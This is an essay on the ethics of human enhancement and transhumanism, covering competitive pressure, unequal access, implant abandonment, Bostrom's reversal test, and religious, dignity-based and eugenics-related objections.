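Sparrow acknowledges that his argument also depends on how fast enhancements improve. If they improve over decades, people will become outdated about as slowly as they do now. The twentieth-century rise in IQ scores offers a rough test. Scores rose three points a decade, so people born 20 years apart differed by about six points, and this did not make 40-year-olds unemployable. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise reflected real ability, and experience also helped older workers. Still, the rise suggests that gains of a few points per decade would be tolerable.

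Current embryo selection probably belongs in this slower category, because choosing among ten embryos would add only about 11 or 12 points even with perfect scores. Iterated selection might be fast enough to cause the problem Sparrow describes, but nobody can do it yet.

A defender of enhancement can also say that Maya would benefit from the wealth and discoveries of the people who overtook her. Sparrow grants that she might be better off materially than if nobody had been enhanced. But he doubts that rich societies would share the gains generously, and he argues that once people have enough to live on, they care a lot about how they compare with others. He adds that different generations of enhancement might not work well together. Adults enjoy a game of bridge less if they have to include a small child, and much more capable people might have similar reasons to leave Maya out.

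I think the material benefits deserve more weight than Sparrow gives them, at least in medicine. Someone cured of cancer by an enhanced researcher might gladly put up with a lot of envy.

### Pressure from employers and armies

An employer can pressure workers to accept an implant without ordering them to, by promoting the people who get more done. In 2008 the journal Nature polled its readers about drugs that improve concentration, and 1,400 people replied. Most thought healthy children shouldn't take them, but a third said they would feel pressure to give them to their children if other children at school were taking them. The readers chose whether to answer, so the exact share means little, but those who would feel pressure are in the same position as the parents in Bognar's table.

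Armed forces can apply much stronger pressure. For years the US Air Force offered amphetamines, known as "go pills", to pilots on long missions. Taking them was officially voluntary, but the consent form warned that a commander could declare a pilot who refused them unfit for a mission. In 2002 two American pilots in Afghanistan mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers, killing four. The pilots' lawyers blamed the pills and said the men had felt unable to refuse them. The Air Force denied that the drugs were responsible. Even if the Air Force was right, pilots are not very free to refuse a pill when refusing could harm their careers.

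Countries can put pressure on one another too. Zack Lynch, who ran a trade group for neurotechnology companies and so had an interest in the answer, asked in Discover (2009) whether the United States could ban enhancing drugs and still compete if millions of workers in India or China used them. No drug has yet given a country such an advantage, but military planners take the idea seriously. In 2021 the British and German defence ministries published a joint study of human augmentation, which suggested that national interest, rather than ethical argument, might ultimately decide whether armies used it.

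In *Beyond Humanity?*, Buchanan asks whether a reasonably liberal and democratic society may pursue enhancement. A reviewer of the book objects that one society's decision affects all the others, as it does with nuclear weapons.

### Who gets it, and who can take it away

Some people would never get the chance to refuse enhancement because they couldn't afford it. Bognar compares enhancement to the medical discoveries of the eighteenth century, which at first helped only people rich enough to buy oranges against scurvy or bark from Peru against malaria. By the early 1800s, members of the English royal family were living 12.5 years longer than the general population. Most people eventually got the same treatments, but by then the rich had better ones.

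Buchanan has argued that some earlier enhancements, such as literacy and mobile phones, began with elites but then spread quickly. In *Get Ready For Cognitive Enhancement*, Andersen (2012) asked him whether new ones would do the same, and Buchanan said it depended on the kind. People hoping to keep pace with AI most want brain interfaces and the genetic engineering of embryos, and he conceded that these would probably be very expensive and might cause serious inequality.

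Bognar uses a second game to show how a society might divide into enhanced and unenhanced people. Two people each get ½ if neither enhances. If only one does, that person gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets ½(1 − *c*), where *c* is the harm widespread enhancement does to society.

| Social cost, *c* | Each person's payoff if both enhance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (a net benefit) | 1 | Everyone enhances and gains |
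| 0.5 | 0.25 | Everyone enhances and loses |
| 2 | −0.5 | Half the population enhances |
| 4 | −1.5 | A quarter enhances |

When the cost is above 1, a person does best by enhancing only if the other person doesn't. Bognar concludes that the rich would enhance and the poor would give way. This doesn't follow from the game alone, because at a cost of 2, people who meet at random get 0.25 on average whether they enhance or not. The lasting inequality comes from his further assumption that advantaged people can secure the benefits and avoid the harms, which is plausible given how the rich have usually fared with new medicine.

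Bognar argues that unequal enhancement can harm those who miss out, because healthier people have an advantage in the competition for jobs. So he rejects the objection that a ban would only make the rich worse off and help nobody. But he doesn't conclude that governments should always ban enhancement, since we transplant organs even though there are too few for everyone. He suggests that public health systems could provide enhancements once the price falls, starting with those that do the most good for the money.

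People who get an implant depend on the company that made it. Second Sight sold an artificial retina to more than 350 blind people, then ran short of money and stopped supporting it. Some recipients were left with failing devices that nobody could repair. Sparrow imagines a worse case, in which a person never learned to read because an implant connected them directly to the internet. If the manufacturer closed, that person would be worse off than if they had never had the implant.

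Losing a working implant can hurt as well. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of a brain implant that warned her when a seizure was likely, and she came to feel that the device was part of her. When NeuroVista, the company behind the implant, ran out of money, she and her husband offered to remortgage their house to keep it, but surgeons removed it. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues, who described her case in 2023, asked whether removing such a device might violate a person's rights. If a merger with AI worked as its supporters hope, a company's bankruptcy could take away far more of someone's mind.

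### What evolution might favour

The losers in these races at least remain people with human interests, but Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution" raised the worry that a long enough competition might eliminate much of what people value, even if it kept producing intelligent and complex beings.

Humans spend a lot of time on music, jokes, friendship and play. Some of these may have helped our ancestors win mates or allies by showing off their abilities. But uploads that could copy themselves wouldn't need to attract a mate, and might prove their abilities with a test result. Those that gave up everything except work and copying would multiply faster. Bostrom also imagined uploads replacing parts of their own minds with more efficient standard modules until nobody conscious was left.

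A small difference in growth would be enough. Suppose two equally large groups of uploads start out together. The workaholics grow by 3 percent in each round of copying, while the others keep some time for pleasure and grow by 2 percent. After 500 rounds, there are

(1.03 ÷ 1.02)<sup>500</sup> ≈ 131

workaholics for every upload that still enjoys itself. Human generations would take more than 10,000 years to get through 500 rounds, but software could do it very quickly.

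In the calculation, the pleasure-loving group still grows to about 20,000 times its starting size. It is in danger only if resources run out or the larger group takes what it has. Farming is an uncomfortable precedent. Early farmers were often shorter and sicker than the foragers around them, but farming fed more people per square kilometre, and farmers took over most of the good land. Foragers who preferred their old life could keep it only where farmers didn't want to live.

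Joyless minds also may not be better workers. Curiosity and friendship may help people solve problems and cooperate, and those advantages could survive in uploads. Bostrom described a joyless future as possible but didn't claim it was the most likely one.

His remedy was global coordination, which might tax the beings that multiplied at the expense of everything else, or subsidize those that kept what we value. He thought this might require what he calls a singleton, a single top-level authority able to prevent threats to its own control. It could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) argues that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve. But he accepts that a singleton could also be bad, and then there would be no rival government to help its victims. A treaty on a few dangerous kinds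 of copying would be a much safer start, if countries could check that others were keeping to it.

### What people say they would accept

In November 2021, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 10,000 American adults about a brain chip that would help people think faster and more accurately. Only one in five said they would want the chip. Thirteen percent thought its widespread use would be good for society, while 56 percent thought it would be bad. Yet about six in ten expected that if the chips became common, most people would feel pressure to get one.

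Americans view genetic interventions more favourably. In the same survey, they split almost evenly on whether they would want gene editing to reduce their own baby's risk of serious disease. In a 2023 study, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked more than 6,800 Americans about raising a child's chance of attending a top university from 3 to 5 percent. Assuming the service was free and safe, 38 percent said they would probably use embryo selection for this and 28 percent gene editing, compared with 68 percent for a course preparing the child for the entrance test.

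Meyer and colleagues also told some respondents that 90 percent of people in their position used the service, and others that only 10 percent did. Those who heard the higher figure were more willing to use it. This is weak evidence about what parents would do in a clinic, but it suggests that people who refused enhancement at first could accept it once it became common. Pew asked its questions before Neuralink had put an implant in anyone, so opinions may have changed since.

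### Rules that could limit a race

Heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that children pass on to their own children, already faces the strictest limits. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 70 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and another five prohibited it with possible exceptions. They found no country that explicitly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has stopped the FDA from considering applications to try it. Even so, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that investors including Sam Altman were backing Preventive, a company that hopes to edit embryos to prevent disease and had looked at working in countries with looser rules.

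The United States restricts embryo selection far less than Britain does, and American clinics can score embryos for intelligence. British clinics may not select embryos on such scores, but the Guardian reported in December 2025 that some patients were asking for their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that bans don't work because people will travel to avoid them. Bognar replies that this doesn't make enhancement harmless. Even a ban that some people evade could slow a race considerably, since most parents won't fly abroad for a few IQ points, though it would give an advantage to families who can afford the flight.

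Most new rules on neurotechnology protect privacy. Chile changed its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024. UNESCO's member states went further in November 2025, adopting a nonbinding recommendation that advises against using neurotechnology on children except for treatment and warns about its use to monitor workers.

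Privacy laws would stop an employer from reading Ruth's brain data without permission, but not from hiring a faster architect. Since 2006, Wisconsin has banned anyone from requiring a person to have a microchip implanted, and American employers may not use genetic information when they hire. But neither rule prevents a company from rewarding the better performance that an implant or a selected gene produces.

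Sparrow argues that governments have the power to go further. They already decide which research to fund, and they license the surgeons and doctors who would have to install many enhancements. An implant for healthy people would need a regulator's approval, although American doctors can legally use an approved device for purposes the regulator hasn't assessed. Anti-doping rules in sport show that competitors will accept limits when they expect their rivals to face the same tests, though some still cheat. An agreement to limit enhancement at work would be harder to enforce, because employers compete across borders and have no shared regulator. Governments could more easily make refusal affordable by guaranteeing an income and public services to people who can no longer compete for jobs.

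## Is it good for people to become something other than human?

Even if enhancement were safe and open to everyone, and people could refuse it without losing their jobs or rights, they would still have to decide whether becoming posthuman was desirable. Transhumanists think posthuman lives could be far better than any human life. Their critics doubt this, or think people would lose something more important than what they gained.

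### Goods that people cannot yet imagine

In his essay "Transhumanist Values", Nick Bostrom compares humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee lacks the brain capacity to understand what it is like to read a novel or argue about philosophy. Bostrom thinks human brains probably limit us in the same way, so the thoughts, feelings and relationships open to us may be a tiny part of what is possible.

A good that only other beings can enjoy gives us no obvious reason to change, so Bostrom draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value. Lewis proposed that something is valuable to you if you would want to want it once you knew it fully and thought about it clearly. On this account, music that only posthumans could follow might already be valuable to you, even though you can't imagine it.

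Bostrom and Ord (2006) make a similar point in *The Reversal Test*. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the level of modern people. The tribe could hardly have foreseen modern technology, let alone poetry or humour.

The story is a good answer to the claim that posthuman goods can't exist because nobody can describe them, but it doesn't show that a particular enhancement would lead to them. The tribe couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons either, and some minds cleverer than ours might have lives that nobody would want.

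Bostrom has also described a more gradual route, in which a person first becomes healthier, then remembers and understands more, then hears more in music and feels more for other people. This route requires less trust, because each change extends something people already value. But the further the person goes, the less we can rely on our present values to judge whether to continue.

### The reversal test

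Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord suspect that many people oppose enhancement because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. They cite a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of the group with the reliable supply and 58 percent of the other group preferred to keep what they had. In each group, fewer than 6 percent chose what the other group had.

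To check for this bias, Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test. Suppose a safe, cheap treatment would make everyone slightly more intelligent. Anna opposes it because she thinks cleverer people would get bored more easily and invent worse weapons. The test goes like this:

1. Ask Anna whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. By her own reasoning, people would then be easier to satisfy and worse at building weapons.
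2. She will almost certainly say no. She therefore believes that the present level is better than one slightly above it or slightly below it.
3. This would be a remarkable coincidence. Average intelligence could have settled at many levels, and few of them can be better than the levels on both sides.
4. So Anna needs to explain why the present level is one of the few. If she can't, she may be suffering from status quo bias.

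The entry *reversal test* on LessWrong, a discussion website, applies the same reasoning to lifespan. Someone who thinks longer lives would be bad should either welcome shorter ones or explain why the present length is best.

Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that Anna might offer:

| Anna's reason for keeping the present level | Bostrom and Ord's reply |
|---|---|
| Evolution has already found the best level | Large brains once used scarce food and made birth more dangerous, but these limits matter less now. Evolution also favours having descendants over living well |
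| The change would be disruptive, for example to schools | The disruption would happen once, but the benefits would last |
| Something might go badly wrong | Something might also go unexpectedly well, and cleverer people could cope better with dangers such as pandemics |
| We have no duty to replace people with different, better-off people | Hardly anyone would eat lead paint to lower their own intelligence, so why wouldn't a small rise be good for them? |

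They add a second story for readers who still worry about disruption. A chemical gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, so people take a gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Years later the chemical disappears, and people gradually become cleverer than they were before the accident. If it seems absurd to poison the water again to prevent this, it is hard to see why the same rise in intelligence would have been bad without the accident.

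This is a strong argument for modest enhancement, but Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes. It would be a coincidence if our present level of intelligence were exactly the best one for us, but much less of a coincidence if the best level lay somewhere between ours and that of a being a million times cleverer. A transhumanist could repeat the test after every small step, but might eventually conclude that it was best to stop.

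The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought we should cherish valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. This preference isn't obviously a bias. Few parents, for example, would swap their child for a more talented one. If humanity is valuable in this way, we have a reason to keep humans in existence, but that wouldn't require us to prevent posthumans from living alongside them.

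### Agar's case for staying close to human

Nicholas Agar, who also argues against uploading, accepts what he calls moderate enhancement, which raises a person's abilities to levels within or near the present human range. He rejects radical enhancement, which would raise them far beyond that range.

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar agrees that greater abilities are usually more useful. Someone who only wants to travel 26 miles should take the fastest vehicle. But people run marathons for the experience, and its value depends on human limits. A person who could run the course in ten minutes would get little of what today's runners enjoy.

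In *Enhancement*, the legal philosopher Danaher considers the related objection that limits give life its stakes and meaning. He replies that posthumans would have limits too, so the ten-minute runner could find a harder race. Agar can answer that this race might be wonderful for the runner but would mean very little to us, and we are the ones deciding whether to change.

He also argues that radical enhancement could change what a person cares about. In *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens replace people with contented duplicates, who assure everyone else that they will be happy after the change. The humans are right to run away. Even if they would be glad afterwards, the change may not be good for them as they are now, when they have to decide.

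The comparison with growing up applies here too. A six-year-old might be appalled to learn that she will one day like talking more than playing, but she would be wrong to refuse to grow up. Agar could reply that adults already have marriages, friendships and work that they understand and care about, whereas a child is still learning what to value.

As with replacing a brain, a gradual change would be safer, because a person could stop if she disliked the result. Agar's argument also applies mainly to people who already have human attachments, because a child who was posthuman from birth would never have had them to lose.

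### Gifts and designed children

The reversal test applies only to the consequences of enhancement, and Bostrom and Ord leave open whether other moral rules might forbid it. The philosopher Michael Sandel worries about the attitude behind enhancement. In *The Case against Perfection*, he argues that parents should accept their children as gifts rather than treat them as products of their ambition. He calls this "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William F. May. Sandel doesn't object to curing a sick child, because he thinks medicine restores a child's natural abilities and doesn't express the wish for mastery he sees in enhancement.

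Sandel also worries that enhancement would weaken solidarity. Successful people who see their talents as good luck have reason to help those who were less lucky. He fears that if people could choose their talents, the successful would think they deserved everything they had, and might blame others for being born without the right enhancements.

The bioethicist Leon Kass writes that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanizing, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might be too. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies that nature gives us cancer, malaria and dementia, and that human nature includes tendencies to murder and rape. So we can't decide whether something is good by asking whether it is natural.

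That reply works better against Kass than against Sandel, who doesn't think we should accept everything nature gives us. A better reply to Sandel is that parents can be overbearing with or without genetics. He criticizes parents who push their children relentlessly in sport and school. A mother could choose an embryo with a high score for intelligence and still love a son who hated books. His prediction about solidarity is plausible, but many rich people already think they deserve their success, even though nobody chose their genes.

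The philosopher Jürgen Habermas considers the child's side of the relationship. Suppose Maya, who fell behind younger workers in the previous section, knew that her parents had chosen some of her genes in the hope of having a musician. She could argue with them about piano lessons and eventually quit, but she couldn't argue with a decision they made before she was born. Habermas thinks this could prevent her from seeing herself as the author of her own life and as her parents' equal. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, since we can assume the child would have agreed.

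Bostrom answers that Maya would have just as much choice as if chance had picked her genes. She might have more choice if the genes gave her a better memory or a longer life. The philosopher Hans Jonas had warned that such choices would leave future people in bondage to the dead. Bostrom replies that future people will have better technology than we do, and could become less intelligent or live shorter lives if they preferred.

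Bostrom's reply is convincing for general abilities, which Maya could use however she liked. It is less convincing if her parents chose a narrow talent at the expense of other abilities, or if she couldn't reverse the change as easily as he expects. It also doesn't fully answer Habermas's worry about equality, because Maya might have every option open to her and still resent that her parents had made the choice.

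Embryo selection complicates the argument. If Maya's parents picked her from ten embryos, they didn't alter her, and she would probably never have existed without their choice. She can hardly complain that they should have left her as she was, though she might still feel that they wanted her for her scores.

### A shared human nature and equal rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks enhancement threatens the basis of equal rights. People differ in strength, intelligence and character, yet liberal democracies treat them as equals. He believes this equal treatment depends on an essential human quality, which he calls Factor X. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he describes it as a combination of reason, moral choice and emotion that can't be reduced to any one of them. He fears that if enhancement changed this quality in some people, nobody would have a secure reason to treat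 everyone as equals.

Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence of character, which people already have to very different degrees. He thinks posthumans could have both. First Things' *Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"* quotes his view that dignity depends on "what we are and what we have the potential to become", not on our ancestry.

He also accuses Fukuyama of treating moral status as if there were only a fixed amount of it. Western societies extended full rights to men without property, women and people who weren't white, and no one else lost moral status as a result.

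This precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because those groups had been equal to the people in power all along. Posthumans would be the first newcomers with far greater abilities than the people admitting them, which raises the question of whether they would recognize our rights. If moral status rises with ability, they could claim a higher status than ours.

Allen Buchanan argues that moral status has a threshold. Anyone who can understand moral reasons and act on them has full status, and greater intelligence doesn't raise it. A professor, for example, has no greater right to life than her students. This is the most natural way to defend equality between humans and posthumans, and it doesn't require them to share a biological nature. But much more powerful beings might reject our threshold and invent a higher one.

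The legal scholar George Annas and his colleagues predict that posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that humans might attack first. Bostrom points out that the tallest 90 percent of people could already gang up on the shortest tenth, but laws and institutions prevent that. He also expects many degrees of enhancement rather than two opposing species.

His comparison works for people who are healthier or somewhat cleverer than their neighbours, but not for a being that could overpower all the institutions at once. Bostrom accepts that such a being would be different, and says that anyone who created one would have to make sure it had humane inclinations. A successful merger with superintelligence could produce such a being, so the argument for moderate enhancement doesn't apply to such a merger.

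Bostrom's other meaning of dignity has critics too. In The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom*, Charles Rubin objects that Bostrom borrows the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's account of dignity as a quality but ignores passages where Kolnai warns against the kind of world Bostrom hopes for. Kolnai associated dignity with composure and restraint. Someone who never stopped redesigning herself might have little of either, though a posthuman with good control of her emotions could have plenty of both.

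### Religious objections

The Catholic Church has recently published several criticisms of transhumanism. The earliest is in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI by two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. The note says that transhumanists see the body more as an obstacle than as part of who a person is. In Catholic teaching, body and soul form a single nature, so the body is not a container from which someone could remove the real person.

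*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a document by the International Theological Commission that Pope Leo XIV approved for publication, develops the criticism. It asks whether "resentment" towards real life is a good starting point for progress, and compares transhumanism to Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that sought to free people from the material world. The commission also fears that enhanced people could come to see others as superfluous. It cites disabled people as a challenge to this way of thinking, since vulnerability and dependence are part of every human life.

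In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI, Leo XIV (2026) adds that people often flourish through their limitations. Illness, failure and the loss of someone they love can teach them compassion and bring them closer to others. He welcomes technology that relieves suffering, but thinks trying to eliminate suffering altogether would extinguish love and desire too.

The charge of despising the body fits Hans Moravec, who called it "mere jelly", far better than someone who hopes to be hiking at 110. As for limits, Danaher points out that living 40 years longer wouldn't abolish death, and that our progress against famine and infant mortality didn't make life meaningless. Leo would surely agree about famine, but ageing is a harder case because many transhumanists regard it as a disease, while he includes old age among the conditions through which people can mature.

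The reversal test also raises a problem for the argument that suffering teaches compassion. Nobody would spread dementia to give families more opportunities to be kind, so it's hard to see why we should keep the dementia we have for that reason. Leo can answer that he supports treating the sick, and that his main objection is that people become "more than human" through God's grace, which he believes no technology can provide. Readers who don't believe in God have no reason to accept this, and even those who do could accept it and still want a better memory.

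Some religious people go further and see technology as part of God's plan. In the nineteenth century, the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fyodorov argued that humanity's common task was to use science to resurrect the dead. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, affirms that God ordained science and technology as means to exaltation, in which people become like God. The Christian Transhumanist Association describes working against illness and death as part of a mission to renew creation. Both groups are small and don't speak for any church.

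Religious transhumanists agree with Leo that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation, but they differ from him in how much they hope technology can do. Mares (2026) reports a warning in the theologians' document that people who put total trust in machines may replace the living God with a "virtual God". Religious transhumanists would answer that they trust God to work through human inventions, as most believers already do when they see a doctor.

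### Eugenics and the AI companies

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to transhumanism on political grounds. In a 2024 paper, they argued that transhumanism and six related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, descend from twentieth-century eugenics and now drive the race to build AGI. They call the group TESCREAL, after the movements' initials. They also object to whom transhumanism serves and to its vision of the future.

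Transhumanism has a historical link to eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by influencing who had children, and American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 2023 Bostrom apologized for a 1996 email to a transhumanist mailing list in which he used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He said he completely repudiated the email.

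It is harder to prove that transhumanism descends directly from eugenics. Max More says that he defined modern transhumanism before Huxley's use of the word came to light. Huxley's ideas could still have influenced the movement without the word, but it also drew on science fiction, computing and the Enlightenment, and most of its hopes have little to do with controlling who has children.

Transhumanists' main reply is that eugenic states forced people, whereas transhumanists want individuals to choose. Bostrom calls the coercive programmes thoroughly discredited and opposes imposing a single solution on everyone. Offering Maya's parents a genetic test is morally very different from sterilizing people by force.

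But eugenics wasn't always compulsory. In the 1920s, American fairs gave medals to the winners of "Fitter Families" contests. Agar himself called his 2004 defence of parents' choices *Liberal Eugenics*. Critics of voluntary eugenics object to ranking people by their supposed genetic quality, which can do harm even if nobody uses force. Their objection is similar to Leo's warning that a society that tries to perfect people may come to see some lives as less worthy.

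Preventing a condition doesn't have to express contempt for people who have it. A pregnant woman who takes folic acid to reduce the risk of spina bifida isn't insulting people with spina bifida. The objection that a choice expresses contempt is much stronger when clinics rank embryos by intelligence and buyers talk as if a higher score made a better person.

Torres's July 2026 essay on the merge is mainly about motive. In May, Sam Altman had written that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and not to replace them. Torres contrasts this with Altman's earlier statement that a merger was our best chance, and with his 2016 remark that he would love to have his brain uploaded. The earlier statements are good evidence that Altman has hoped for more than useful tools.

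Torres's predictions are less well supported. Torres asks whether everyone would be allowed to merge and answers "Obviously not", citing billionaires' gated communities and bunkers. These show that some rich people like to live apart, not that a company would turn away paying customers. Torres also expects uploaded people to dissolve into one hive mind, but being able to share memories doesn't mean they would have to share them.

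Torres makes a stronger point in asking who would own the computers that uploaded people lived on. Danaher, who is much more sympathetic to enhancement, suggests that control over the means of enhancement may be the greatest ethical challenge of our time.

AI companies benefit from the belief that people must merge with superintelligence, but transhumanist beliefs don't always serve the companies' interests. Transhumanism is older than these companies, and some of their fiercest opponents, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, came from the transhumanist movement.

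Even if Gebru and Torres were right about all the history and motives, posthuman lives might still be good, just as a medicine can work even if a company profits from selling it. History and motives matter more when we decide whom to trust with power, and people with a financial interest in enhancement shouldn't be the only ones deciding what counts as an improvement.

Bostrom would let each person decide whether to become posthuman. This is a good answer for a memory drug, which mainly affects the person who takes it, but a much weaker one for superintelligence. If a company built a superintelligence so that its customers could merge with it, people who never wanted to be posthuman would have to live with the result.
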